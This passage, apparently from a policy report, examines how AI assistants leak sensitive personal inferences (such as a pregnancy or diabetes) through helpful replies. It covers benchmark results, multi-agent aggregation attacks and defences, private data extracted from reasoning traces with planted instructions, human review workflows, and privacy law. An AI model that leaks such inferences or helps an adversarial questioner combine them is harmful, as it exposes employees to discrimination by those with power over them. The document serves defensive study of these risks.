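| Sonnet-5.5 (Anthropic) | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (Google) | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek) | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 (Meta) | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

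With the privacy instruction, GPT-6.1-Sol never used a listed word, yet the recipient could still name the attribute within three guesses in about a quarter of cases, and on the first guess in 21.0%. The instruction cut inferential leakage by more than a third for GPT-6.1-Sol but by only about a sixth for Gemini-3.8-Flash, which had leaked least to begin with. All five models still met every stated requirement in at least 90% of the cases that had one, and their rates fell by at most 2.3 percentage points.

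### A refrigerator for insulin

Huang and colleagues follow one case from beginning to end. A coordinator invites Paula Phillips to a conference in Chicago and asks whether the hotel should know about any special requirements. The reply needs to mention only a meeting at 11.30 on the Friday, which overlaps with checkout at noon. Under the ordinary instructions, GPT-6.1-Sol mentioned the meeting but also asked for vegetarian breakfasts and a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin. The recipient first guessed that Paula had diabetes. When the model wrote without the diabetes records, the recipient guessed only that she was vegetarian.

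A rule that covers only stated facts would allow this reply, because the word "diabetes" is not in it. Huang and colleagues suggest asking whether the room has a refrigerator, without mentioning the medicine. Paula would get what she needs, and the coordinator would learn very little, because many people want a refrigerator.

The example also exposes a weakness in the comparison between direct and inferential leakage. Most people would say a request to store insulin discloses diabetes. The same is true of "keep kosher", which Huang and colleagues list as a clue to Judaism. A checker that read for meaning would catch both, so the 0.0% in the table partly reflects a narrow list of words. Other clues are subtler, such as those for pregnancy, which include fully cooked food, drinks without alcohol, an aisle seat and a toilet nearby. Nobody would call any of these a disclosure in itself. Huang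 and colleagues do not count the leaks of each kind, so it is hard to say how many a better checker would catch.

The figures also overstate the risk from a single message, because a case counted as a leak if any of the five replies gave the attribute away. For GPT-6.1-Sol with the privacy instruction, the chance that any one reply leaks could be as low as about 5%, if one reply in five leaked in each of those cases, or as high as 25%, if all five did. But the test may also be too lenient, because the recipient knew nothing about the writer, whereas Joan's manager remembers the refused wine. A correct guess among three options is not a probability, so these percentages can't be compared with the 10% threshold in the example rule.

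Perhaps the most important limit of the experiment is the wording of the privacy instruction, which told the model not to overshare details but did not mention what a reader might infer from them. The rest of the prompt asked the model to accommodate the person's needs, which encourages it to volunteer a request for low-salt food. The experiment therefore shows that a rule about stated details does not also keep the model from giving clues. An instruction that explicitly covered clues might work considerably better, but Huang and colleagues did not test one.

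### When the memory does not name the condition

In 24 of the 30 sensitive records, the text named the attribute, so the assistant didn't have to work out what to protect. Joan's assistant had only receipts and appointments. To test a situation more like hers, Huang and colleagues rewrote the records to remove the attribute's name but keep the facts. The tax document, for instance, still itemised insulin but no longer gave a diagnosis. They also tested the opposite, a bare statement such as "The person has type 1 diabetes." GPT-6.1-Sol's results, again for three guesses, were as follows.

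| Form of the sensitive memories | Direct, ordinary | Inferential, ordinary | Inferential, privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 16.2% | 32.6% | 17.8% |
| Record, usually naming the attribute | 10.3% | 40.8% | 25.2% |
| Record without the name | 2.2% | 33.9% | 25.3% |

Removing the name made no difference to leakage under the privacy instruction, so a company that removed the word "pregnant" from its records would probably gain little. Leakage was lowest with the bare statement, perhaps because it gave the model no details to turn into requests. In the 2.2% of cases where the reply named an attribute that the memories never named, the model had presumably inferred it and then told a third party.

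GPT-6.1-Sol and Sonnet-5.5 tended to leak on the same pairings. Across the 98 pairings, their leakage rates under the ordinary instructions had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean that one model's rates could be predicted exactly from the other's. Switching to another developer's model would therefore lower the overall rate but not much change which tasks are risky. An employer could also identify the risky pairings with one model and expect many of them to be risky with the next.

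Huang and colleagues propose two technical remedies, neither of which they tested. One is a filter that removes memories unnecessary for the task before the assistant writes its reply. The other is a second model that rewrites the reply to remove clues. The filter suits Paula's hotel booking, which didn't depend on her diabetes records, but it suits the March project less well because Joan's calendar is relevant to it. Huang and colleagues also suggest that the assistant explain the risk to the user and ask before it sends a revealing message. Paula can decide whether to reveal her own diabetes, but at Joan's company the user is the manager, and asking the manager for approval would itself disclose the information.

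### Facts split among several agents

An older experiment tested whether models could notice a dangerous combination of data while somebody was assembling it. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) uses 119 scenarios in which several agents each hold one harmless table. In one, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second holds purchase records, and the third holds insurance claims. Alice questions them in turn, learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and concludes that he is worried about his heart. Joan's company would be in the same position if separate agents handled calendars, expense claims and leave.

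The scenarios also included harmless conclusions, which the agents should allow. Qwen3-32B always played Alice. It received a correct plan for each scenario and only had to turn it into questions. A curious manager would first have to come up with the plan, so in that respect the test is harder on the agents than ordinary office life. But Qwen3-32B is fairly small by current standards, and a stronger model might have extracted more.

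Patil and colleagues compared several ways of instructing the agents. In the simplest, each agent reasoned step by step about its own table before answering. They then added a list of sensitive combinations and a history of earlier questions. In another version, which they call a theory-of-mind defence, the agent also estimated what Alice already knew and what she was trying to find out. Finally, agents voted on each question, and a single vote against blocked it. The votes came either from one agent answering several times or from all the agents, which shared their histories of questions and answers.

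The first number in each cell is the share of sensitive scenarios in which Alice failed, and the second is the share of harmless ones in which she succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| With the list and the history | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Reasoning about Alice's aims | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
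| One agent voting several times | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| All agents voting | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

The two weaker models did worse than the first row suggests. With Qwen3-32B as the defender, Alice failed in 31.1% of both sensitive and harmless scenarios. With Gemini-2.5-pro, she failed in 34.1% of both. Her failures include her own mistakes, so there is no sign that these models treated sensitive questions differently.

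Reasoning about Alice's aims helped a great deal, but it lowered success on harmless questions by 12 or 13 percentage points on the weaker models and by 2 on GPT-5. A vote among all the agents blocked slightly fewer sensitive attempts, but success on harmless questions was a little higher than with plain reasoning. GPT-5 didn't need most of these methods. Given the list and the history, it blocked 92.1% of sensitive attempts and answered as many harmless questions as before. With so few scenarios, differences of a few points could easily be chance.

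A stricter score counts a pair of scenarios only if Alice failed in the sensitive one and succeeded in its harmless counterpart. The best result was 61.8%, for Gemini-2.5-pro with all agents voting.

All the stronger defences also relied on the list of sensitive combinations. Like a classification guide, the list covers only the combinations its writers thought of. The agents might therefore reason carefully about a manager's aims and still answer a question that depends on an unlisted combination.

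The two experiments used different tasks, so the leaks by models from 2026 in a quarter of cases are not directly comparable with GPT-5's ability to block over 90% of attempts a year earlier. Patil's agents get a direct question and information about which combinations matter, so they only have to decide whether to answer. In InferPriv, nobody asks for anything sensitive, and the assistant gives the clue away while trying to help. The October question about the March project was of this second kind.

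### What models write before they answer

A sensitive fact can appear in a model's written reasoning even if the answer omits it. Tommaso Green and colleagues found in 2025 that such reasoning often contained users' private data. This data sometimes appeared in the answer too, and an attacker could extract it with planted instructions. When the researchers let the models reason for longer, the answers became more cautious but the reasoning contained more private data.

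Longer reasoning did little to remove clues from replies in InferPriv. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6.1-Sol at three levels of effort. Under the ordinary instructions, direct disclosure fell from 18.1% at the lowest level to 4.9% at the highest, while inferential leakage fell from 45.8% to 39.8%. With the privacy instruction, there was no direct disclosure at any level, and inferential leakage was 29.4%, 25.2% and 28.6% from lowest to highest effort. The model may have spent the extra effort checking for facts it should not state, without working out what the recipient could infer from the rest, but the researchers measured only the replies and cannot confirm this.

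Patil's results give it some support. Asking an agent to work out what Alice knew and wanted improved the weaker models far more than step-by-step reasoning alone did, so what a model reasons about may matter more than how long it reasons. But this kind of reasoning can also reveal what it is meant to protect. With Gemini-2.5-pro as the defender, responses under the stronger defences more often explained why a question was dangerous or how answers from several agents could be combined. If a manager reads that an agent won't discuss Joan's taxi journeys because they could reveal a health condition, the manager learns that Joan may have one. The company would need to give the manager a fixed reply and restrict access to the stored reasoning as it would to a medical note.

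### Whether models refuse to infer traits on request

A manager might give the assistant Joan's records and ask whether she is pregnant. InferPriv offers some evidence of how a model would respond, because the recipient in its tests was itself a recent commercial model, GPT-5.6-Luna. The prompt described it as "an adversarial inference agent trying to infer private or sensitive attributes". When it read replies that Muse-Spark-1.3 had written under the ordinary instructions, it named the right illness, religion or money problem within three guesses in at least 61% of cases, although many of those replies stated the attribute outright. Huang and colleagues do not report how often GPT-5.6-Luna refused, but a refusal would have produced no guess and lowered the figure, so it cannot have refused consistently.

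The models studied by Monteiro's, Li's and Radway's teams also inferred sensitive traits when asked, and in Li's and Radway's studies they did so from images as well as text. But all these researchers wrote prompts designed to get answers, and none set out to measure refusals. A consumer chatbot asked bluntly about a named colleague might well refuse more often.

Training models to refuse every such request would also rule out using a second model to play the manager and check an assistant's drafts, because a model that never inferred a pregnancy could not warn the company that a draft reveals one. The recipient in InferPriv is a version of that check, and it caught the request for an insulin refrigerator. Joan's employer would therefore want the same model to refuse the manager but answer the checking program, and would have to prevent the manager from posing as the program.

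## Organising human review of flagged inferences

When a checking program flags a draft answer, a person has to decide what happens to it. Suppose Joan's manager asks about the March project and the assistant drafts "I suggest Priya, because Joan may be away from March." The dependency graph shows that the draft drew on Joan's calendar and expense claims, so the program passes the draft to the second model, which plays the manager. That model's estimate of the probability that Joan is pregnant rises from 3% to 45%, above the 10% threshold in the example rule, so the program flags the draft.

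### From the flag to a decision

The company has to choose what the manager sees while a flagged draft awaits review. If it releases the draft first, the reviewer can later correct the company's records, but the manager will already have read it. If it holds the draft, the delay may itself be a clue. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* recommends that a system return partial results from permitted sources instead of failing entirely. The assistant could immediately answer every staffing question using only skills, current workload and booked leave, and say so each time. The manager would get an incomplete but usable answer.

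The follow-up has to be uniform too. If fuller answers about most employees arrive an hour later but none ever arrives about Joan, people can infer that something about her was withheld. The company could send a second answer to every staffing question at nine the next morning, repeating the first one where a reviewer has withheld something. This works only if second answers about other employees often add nothing either.

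The flag should go to a reviewer outside Joan's reporting line, not to a personnel officer who will decide her pay. According to *Authorization Propagation*, an independent reviewer should be able to judge the case from the record alone, without running the request again or looking up current permissions. The record has to show whether the assistant was entitled to each source at the time, whether it was allowed to combine them, and whether the manager was entitled to the result. Relying on the record is sensible because permissions may have changed since October. But such a record also puts all the evidence of a pregnancy into one file, which nobody at the company had before.

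A compromise is to open the record in stages. The first screen could show the draft with a code in place of Joan's name, the recipient's role, the purpose, the kinds of records used and the rule that triggered the flag. The reviewer would have to enter a reason to open the receipts or the calendar. In this case the first screen is enough to show that the draft hints at a long absence and relies partly on expense claims, so the reviewer withholds it and leaves the manager with the first answer. The reviewer only has to decide whether the draft would lead the manager to think Joan is pregnant, which doesn't require deciding whether she is.

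Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action by an AI agent to a person and contest it afterwards. The company should therefore record who reviewed the draft, when, under which version of the rule, what they opened, what they decided and why. The reviewer can give a reason without mentioning a pregnancy, for example "withheld: source not permitted for staffing".

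It is harder to settle how long to keep the record. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a law on automated decisions whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, requires companies to keep, for at least three years, records demonstrating their compliance. That can conflict with the state's 24-hour deletion rule for some sensitive inferences. Joan's employer would face only the three-year requirement, because the deletion rule does not cover employees, but a large letting agency could face both. The agency could delete the conclusion and keep the reasons, but would then find it harder to show that the reviewer had judged correctly.

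The company should also use reviewers' decisions to improve the rule. If reviewers keep withholding staffing answers that rely on expense claims, the company can bar the assistant from using claims for staffing, so that it stops drafting such answers. Someone other than the reviewer should approve the change and test it on old cases, or one reviewer's habits could become policy. If a mistake is found after release, *Authorization Propagation* requires the system to flag for review every delivered result that depended on it, such as a staff rota based on a false note about Joan, and to carry the correction forward.

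### How many flags there are to read

Suppose a large employer's assistant produces 100,000 outputs a day, and 0.5% of them, or 500, contain a sensitive conclusion. The detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,500:

0.90 × 500 = 450 correct flags

0.05 × 99,500 = 4,975 wrong flags

Reviewers then receive 5,425 flags a day, of which about 8% are correct (the detector's precision). At three minutes each, the flags take about 271 hours to review, or a day's work for 45 people reviewing for six hours each. With only 20 reviewers, the backlog would grow by about 3,000 flags a day, and they would soon be unable to read every flagged answer before its release. An employer whose assistant produced 5,000 outputs a day would still need about 14 hours of daily review.

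These proportions are invented but plausible. *Authorization Propagation* cites a protocol for AI agents that referred 6.1% of actions to people, compared with 5.4% here, and automatically blocked another 14.4%.

Precision is low mainly because sensitive conclusions are rare. A detector that caught all 500 would still have a precision of only 9% if it wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. As the table shows, reducing wrong flags improves precision far more than catching more of the sensitive conclusions.

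| Arrangement | Flags read per day | Hours | Sensitive outputs among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5,425 | 271 | 450 | 8% |
| Wrong flags cut to 1% | 1,445 | 72 | 450 | 31% |
| Wrong flags cut to 0.1% | 550 | 27 | 450 | 82% |
| Wrong flags cut to 1%, but only 70% caught | 1,345 | 67 | 350 | 26% |
| Starting case, sorted by severity | 855 | 43 | 232 | 27% |
| Starting case, one flag in ten at random | 543 | 27 | 45 | 8% |

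The fourth row is probably more realistic than the second, because a detector that raises fewer false alarms usually misses more sensitive outputs. In the fourth row, it would miss 150 a day instead of 50.

For the row on severity, suppose a program sorts the flags by how much harm the output could do. It puts 500 in the top group, such as statements about a named person's health addressed to someone with power over them, and 200 of these flags are correct. The middle group has 1,425 flags, of which 150 are correct, and the minor group has 3,500, of which 100 are correct. Reviewers read all of the top group, a fifth of the middle one and 2% of the minor one. This saves 228 hours a day but leaves 4,570 flagged outputs unread. If the company releases them, 218 sensitive conclusions go out. If it withholds them, it blocks 4,352 harmless answers. It could release the minor group and withhold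 the middle one, but then it depends heavily on how the program classifies harm, and the program may class a remark about someone's lunch as minor even though it can reveal their religion.

Random sampling is much better for measuring the detector than for protecting people. Reviewing a sample of 400 flags takes 20 hours and would usually estimate precision to within about three percentage points of the true figure, but the sample would include only about 33 of the 450 sensitive outputs that were flagged. Sampling is also poor at measuring what the detector misses. Only 50 of the 94,575 unflagged outputs are sensitive, so a random daily sample of 1,000 would take 50 hours to review and contain none of them on 59% of days. Estimating misses by planting test outputs with known answers would take less work.

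Amending the rule may save the most time. If 40% of the wrong flags came from dental appointments, exempting those appointments would remove 1,990 flags and almost 100 hours of work a day.

### What reviewers learn

The company reviews flagged drafts to keep conclusions like Joan's pregnancy from people who should not have them, but the review exposes those conclusions to the reviewers. In the starting case, reviewers would read 450 sensitive conclusions a day, along with nearly 5,000 other outputs that may contain personal details. A stranger in another city who knows of Joan's possible pregnancy is much less of a threat to her than her manager is, but a reviewer who works at the same site as Joan may not be.

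Replacing Joan's name with a code takes little work and is often enough, because a reviewer can tell that "Employee 4417 may be away from March" hints at a long absence without knowing who the employee is. A program can check separately whether that employee has allowed the manager to know. But in a small company, the trade fair, the project and the Thursday appointments may identify Joan anyway. Removing more details makes her harder to identify but also makes the case harder to judge.

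Another remedy is to show the reviewer the evidence without the conclusion. The reviewer would see appointments, taxi fares and a cancelled flight, and say whether they are a proper basis for a staffing answer. This keeps the assistant's guess from influencing the reviewer, who may never learn of it if it is wrong. If the guess is right, this protects Joan poorly, since anyone who knows about antenatal check-ups can draw the same conclusion from the records. Showing only the kinds of records, as on the first screen above, avoids this problem. The reviewer can then decide whether expense claims belong in a staffing answer, but not whether a particular calendar entry reveals something private.

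The company could instead accept that reviewers will learn sensitive facts, and bar them from using those facts. American prosecutors do this when they seize files that may include confidential communications between a lawyer and a client. A filter team of lawyers and agents with no part in the case reads the files first and passes on only what the prosecutors may see. Team members are not allowed to tell the prosecutors what is in the rest.

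American courts have allowed many filter teams but not all. In 2019 a federal appeals court stopped one from reviewing emails seized from a Baltimore law firm. The court objected that prosecutors' colleagues were deciding questions of privilege that a judge should have decided. It noted that 99.8% of the roughly 52,000 emails were not to or from the client under investigation and did not mention his surname. It also noted that the same prosecutors' office was pursuing other clients of the firm. In 2021 another appeals court approved a procedure in which the people claiming privilege reviewed the documents before the filter team did.

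Both objections apply to a company. Most of what its reviewers read would concern people the assistant had concluded nothing sensitive about, and a reviewer with no role in Joan's case might still have to choose between her and someone else for a promotion next year. The company could use the log of opened cases to exclude reviewers from later decisions about the people in those cases. It would be harder to stop a reviewer from acting on the knowledge informally, and a small firm may have nobody distant enough from Joan. An outside reviewing firm would solve that problem, but the company would have to send her data to another organisation.

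The last remedy is to ask Joan. She usually knows whether she is pregnant, so nobody else has to learn anything. The message should name the records and not the guess, such as "An answer to a staffing question used your calendar and expense claims. May your manager receive it?" Naming the guess would be cruel if she had just lost a pregnancy, and alarming if the records pointed to an illness she did not know she had. The company cannot send such a message for every flag, since more than nine in ten flags are wrong. It would do better to rely on permissions staff have recorded in advance, and to ask individually only when a reviewer has found a good reason.

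The Colorado Attorney General's privacy rules set standards the company could borrow for such a request. Silence does not count as consent, no answer may be preselected, and "yes" and "no" must be equally prominent and take about the same number of steps. A website should not keep interrupting someone who has already declined. Refusing should also have no consequences for Joan, so the manager should keep the first answer and never learn that anyone asked her.

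### Five possible decisions

A reviewer can release the draft, release it in weaker form, withhold it, delete a stored conclusion or seek consent. The standard of proof should concern what the draft would tell its recipient, and not whether Joan is pregnant, because a false conclusion can cost her the project too. Let *q* be the chance that the draft would convey a restricted conclusion, *L* the harm of releasing a draft that does so, and *W* the harm of withholding one that does not. Withholding does less expected harm than releasing when

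*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *W*, or equivalently *q* > *W* / (*L* + *W*)

If a wrongful release does four times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the reviewer should withhold any draft with more than a 20% chance of conveying the conclusion. For a remark about a dietary preference, the two harms might be equal, which would raise the threshold to 50%. Reviewers can't estimate these chances precisely, but they can at least see from the calculation that they don't need to be sure before withholding something about health. With the 20% threshold, the standards could be as follows.

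| Decision | When it is suitable | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The draft gives nothing restricted away, or the person has allowed this recipient to know | A chance of 20% or less, or a recorded permission |
| Release in weaker form | The recipient needs part of the answer | The new version meets the standard for release by itself |
| Withhold | No weaker version meets that standard | A chance above 20% |
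| Delete a stored conclusion | A saved note is a guess, or has served its purpose | Provenance shows that it is probably an inference, and nobody needs it as evidence |
| Seek consent | The recipient has a real need that no weaker version meets | Clear evidence of the need, beyond the recipient's word |

A weaker version such as "Joan's availability in spring is uncertain" would fail because it still singles her out. "Joan and Priya both have the skills, so ask all candidates about their availability before you choose" would probably pass. Joan could then decide what to say, though she may find it hard to avoid the subject.

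Deletion needs more proof than withholding because the company cannot undo it. If the note "Joan: pregnant, due April" has already affected a decision, it may be Joan's best evidence that the company treated her unfairly. The reviewer can lock the note while that is in doubt. Deletion should cover only the note and its copies, since the accounts department still needs the taxi receipts.

### Personal, commercial and security matters

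For conclusions about employees, an occupational health nurse would be a good reviewer, because nurses already hear about pregnancies in confidence and don't assign projects. One nurse could not read hundreds of flags a day, so a privacy team would have to handle the routine ones. Many companies in the EU have a data protection officer, who monitors compliance with the GDPR. That officer should probably supervise the reviewers rather than decide cases, since the law forbids officers from taking on tasks that conflict with their monitoring.

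Inferences about commercial secrets should be reviewed by people who already know those secrets. If the assistant concludes from travel bookings and legal invoices that the company is about to be sold, an ordinary reviewer who reads this may then have inside information about its shares. Flags about ownership or unpublished results should therefore go to the company's chief lawyer or a deputy. The lawyer should withhold all guesses about a sale, whether true or false, because staff could otherwise work out the truth from which ones are released.

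Whoever is responsible for managing a security risk should review inferences that bear on it. For example, an assistant might work out from shift rotas and alarm records when a warehouse is unguarded, and the head of security should decide who may know that. If the conclusion could be a state secret, the reviewer also needs a security clearance and enough knowledge of the subject to apply the classification guide. In commercial and security cases, often no individual's consent would settle the matter.

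Some conclusions are private but could also affect the share price, such as that the finance director is seriously ill. The privacy reviewer could take such a case first, and tell the company's lawyer about any absence long enough to matter to investors, without mentioning the illness.

### How Joan could object

Joan can object only if she knows that the assistant used her records. The company could regularly send all staff a summary of which kinds of their records the assistant had used in answers about them, and for what purpose. Joan could then object, without giving a reason, to the use of her receipts for staffing, and the company could apply her objection to later requests too.

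In the EU, the GDPR gives an employee a right to object if her employer relies on its own legitimate interests to use the data. The employer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. But she has to give reasons that relate to her particular situation, which she may not want to describe to her employer.

Colorado's new law goes further on notice by requiring a company to tell a person within 30 days if an automated tool materially influences an important decision that goes against them. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human review the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. In August 2026, the Colorado Attorney General's Office filed draft rules to implement the law. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the notice to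 identify any inference that was a principal reason for the decision, along with the data behind it. The draft gives the example of a job application that failed because of inferences about the applicant's socioeconomic status, drawn from employment history and location.

For Joan, such a notice would be valuable but risky. The draft requires two methods of delivery where the company has them, such as email and post, so someone else at her home could open a letter about a suspected pregnancy.

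Joan might also struggle to correct the guess. Under the draft, if data did not come from the person and the company cannot document it, the person's word is enough to establish that the data is wrong. Joan could then say "that is incorrect" without disclosing her thyroid complaint. But the law itself excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction, and "probably pregnant" looks like a prediction. She could correct a wrong date in her calendar more easily than the conclusion the assistant drew from it.

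It is unclear whether the law would cover the March project. The law covers employees, and the draft treats a refused promotion as an important decision, but the law exempts routine scheduling and workflow management. Joan's case would be stronger if leading the project normally brought a pay rise.

If the law applied, the draft would require the company to suspend the decision where possible during the review, confirm her request within 10 days and answer it within 45 days. If she made the request in October, that would be soon enough for a project that starts in March. If the company ignored her, she could not sue, because only the attorney general can enforce the law. EPIC, an American privacy group, says the law also exempts many of the industries likely to use such tools.

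The final rules may differ from the August draft. The department issued a revised version on 6 October, which still gives people access to inferences about them. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected to parts of the revision on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, arguing that disclosing scores could help fraudsters work out how a model reaches them. This is plausible for a credit score that someone can test with many applications, but a single statement that the assistant thought Joan was pregnant would reveal very little about the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a pending court challenge by the AI company xAI might delay the law.

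### Approval without consideration

In the starting case, a reviewer who released every flagged output without reading it would be right 92% of the time. A high rate of correct decisions therefore does not show that reviewers are considering the outputs. Colorado, California and the EU all have legal tests meant to exclude such automatic approval, but these tests concern decisions about people, not the release of a text.

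Colorado's privacy rules distinguish three levels of human involvement. Processing is "solely automated" if no person takes part, "human reviewed" if someone looks at it without giving it meaningful consideration, and "human involved" only if someone meaningfully considers the data or the output and has authority to change or influence the result. When people opt out of profiling for decisions on matters such as housing or credit, a company must honour the request at the first two levels. It may refuse at the third, but must then explain the logic of the profiling and the role of human involvement.

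The new Colorado law sets a stricter test for the review that someone can request after an unfavourable decision. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, understand the tool's purpose, limits and main factors, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and "not default to the system output". The August draft adds that, where feasible, the reviewer should not have made the original decision or work under the person who did. Management may not steer the reviewer, and automated decision tools may not assist, which would rule out showing the reviewer a model's estimate or summary of the case. The company must also keep the times of the review and a written justification, so a run of approvals ten seconds apart would be hard to defend.

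Crenshaw complains that the October version is still more prescriptive than the law, which Crenshaw says requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. That description omits the requirements that the reviewer consider evidence and not default to the output, which are the ones that rule out automatic approval.

California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, apply the test at an earlier stage. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules cover a tool only if it makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If the rules apply, the company must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to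 claim that a person was involved.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Under the main exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Guidance from European data protection authorities says that a company cannot avoid the article with token human review, and that someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice extended the article to a credit agency's score where a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final decision.

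Suppose Joan's manager reads the assistant's recommendation of Priya and accepts it. Colorado's October draft, as Crenshaw describes it, would presume that the assistant materially influenced the choice, because the manager saw an output about Joan and decided in line with it. Crenshaw objects that this presumption also covers managers who reach the same view independently. But the draft lets a company rebut it, for instance by showing that the manager independently reviewed substantial information, and the manager can prove that more easily than Joan can disprove it.

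If the inference policy has worked, however, the manager may not be able to prove that they considered the recommendation properly. They would have to know what it was based on, and the policy hides the receipts and the suspected pregnancy from them. A reviewer who is allowed to see this information could reconsider the choice instead, but then one more person would see it. It would be simpler to let the assistant base its recommendation only on records that the manager may also read and use for staffing.

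## What existing reviews of automated conclusions show

Some organisations already have people check sensitive conclusions before anyone acts on them, as Joan's employer would. Police units in the EU check conclusions about air passengers, research facilities check statistics drawn from confidential records, and American intelligence agencies check the names in their reports. Michigan's unemployment agency largely failed to do such checks when it used a computer to accuse people of fraud. These reviews weren't designed for language models, but they provide real figures where the workload calculation above used invented ones.

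### Air passengers in the EU

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send their booking data, known as passenger name records, to a Passenger Information Unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the bookings with databases of wanted people and objects. It also applies criteria that describe suspicious travel, such as a last-minute ticket, paid for in cash, on a route popular with drug traffickers. A match with the criteria is an inference, since the booking doesn't record whether the passenger is a smuggler. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) noted that the items in a booking, taken together, can also reveal a passenger's relationships, finances, eating habits or health.

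A member of the unit's staff must review every match individually before passing it to the police or another authority. In the same judgment, C-817/19, the Court upheld the directive but set requirements for this review. Staff need clear, objective criteria so that they treat similar cases alike. They may pass on a match only if it supports a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, and not if they have reason to think the result is discriminatory. They must document the review, and the authority that receives the match must prefer the reviewer's result to the computer's. Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to go to court.

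The Court also ruled out machine learning that changes its own criteria without human intervention or review. It reasoned that nobody might be able to find out why such a system had flagged a passenger, which could make the individual review pointless. The ruling covers only passenger data, but the reasoning also applies to Joan's case, because a dependency graph shows which records the assistant read but not which of them made it prefer Priya.

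The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) adds that a police officer's subjective expectation does not justify using the system. It also says the units must delete data about third parties immediately, except details of anyone who paid for the ticket or is accompanying a child to or from the airport.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) gives the share of passengers whom the software flagged and the share whom staff passed on. The last column is calculated from the other two.

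| Year | Flagged by software | Passed on after review | Share of flags passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 16% |
| 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | 19% |

For every 100,000 passengers in 2019, staff looked at about 590 and cleared about 480 of them. The Court summarised these figures as at least five wrong matches out of six, which is right for 2018 and slightly too high for 2019. In both years, the software was more precise than the detector in the workload calculation, where 8% of flags were correct.

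The figures are less informative about the reviewers, because a match that staff forward may still be wrong, and the European Commission reports that in some countries the units hear little about what happened next. Police and other authorities give confidentiality, data protection and the length of investigations as reasons for this. A reviewer who clears a real trafficker is even less likely to find out. Joan's employer would have the same problem, because nobody will tell a reviewer that a released draft led a manager to guess that someone was pregnant.

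In 2024 Germany's unit processed almost 548 million records on 153.7 million passengers, according to heise online's *BKA*. Comparison with databases produced 207,409 technical hits, according to a paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament. Staff reviewed the hits and passed about 90,000 of them, or 43%, to the border authorities. Officers then took measures based on search notices in 10,426 cases, ranging from establishing where someone was staying to arrest. These are mostly matches with a recorded alert, which a reviewer can test by comparing a date of birth or a passport number. A reviewer has no such record to check a suspicion based on travel habits, or a guess about Joan.

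Germany also spends far more effort on each case than a company could. The system has over 200 staff posts, or about one post for every four database hits per working day. The staff have other duties, so this doesn't measure the time they spend on each hit. But the reviewers in the workload calculation each had to review 120 flags in a six-hour day.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises the Court in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* for setting no minimum precision. It argues that if an error rate above 80% is acceptable whenever a person checks the matches afterwards, there is no real limit on how bad the software may be. It adds that the Court overlooked confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing suspicion. This criticism seems largely right. A wrong match that staff clear does much less harm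 than a wrongful arrest, but somebody has still read an innocent person's bookings, and the Court made the whole system depend on a review whose accuracy nobody had measured. The European Commission is now conducting a new evaluation, according to its *Passenger name record (PNR)*.

### Results leaving a research facility

Secure research facilities have something closer to an inference policy. They let approved researchers analyse confidential health, tax or business records, but not take the records away. Staff check every table, chart or model before it leaves, and ask what an outsider could work out from it. A table might show, for example, that all four pregnant women in a department took sick leave in May. The table names nobody, but a colleague who knows the four women would learn that each of them took sick leave.

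The simplest check is a fixed rule. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English patients' records, tells its users to remove counts of seven or fewer and round the others to the nearest five. Fixed rules are quick and consistent, but they can block a small count that reveals nothing and release two large counts whose difference exposes a person. Felix Ritchie and Mark Elliot therefore argue for case-by-case judgement in *Principles- Versus Rules-Based Output Statistical Disclosure Control in Remote Access Environments* (2015). They treat a threshold as a rule of thumb, so a researcher may argue that a result below it is safe and important, and a checker may refuse a result that meets it.

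Alves and Ritchie argue in *Runners, Repeaters, Strangers and Aliens* (2020) that most outputs are routine, so staff can clear those quickly and concentrate on the unusual ones. This answers the usual objection that judgement takes too much skilled time. The argument draws on operations management rather than a measured comparison of mistakes, but it suits Joan's employer. The company could apply a fixed rule to staffing answers that use expense claims, and keep the reviewers' judgement for drafts like "Joan may be away from March".

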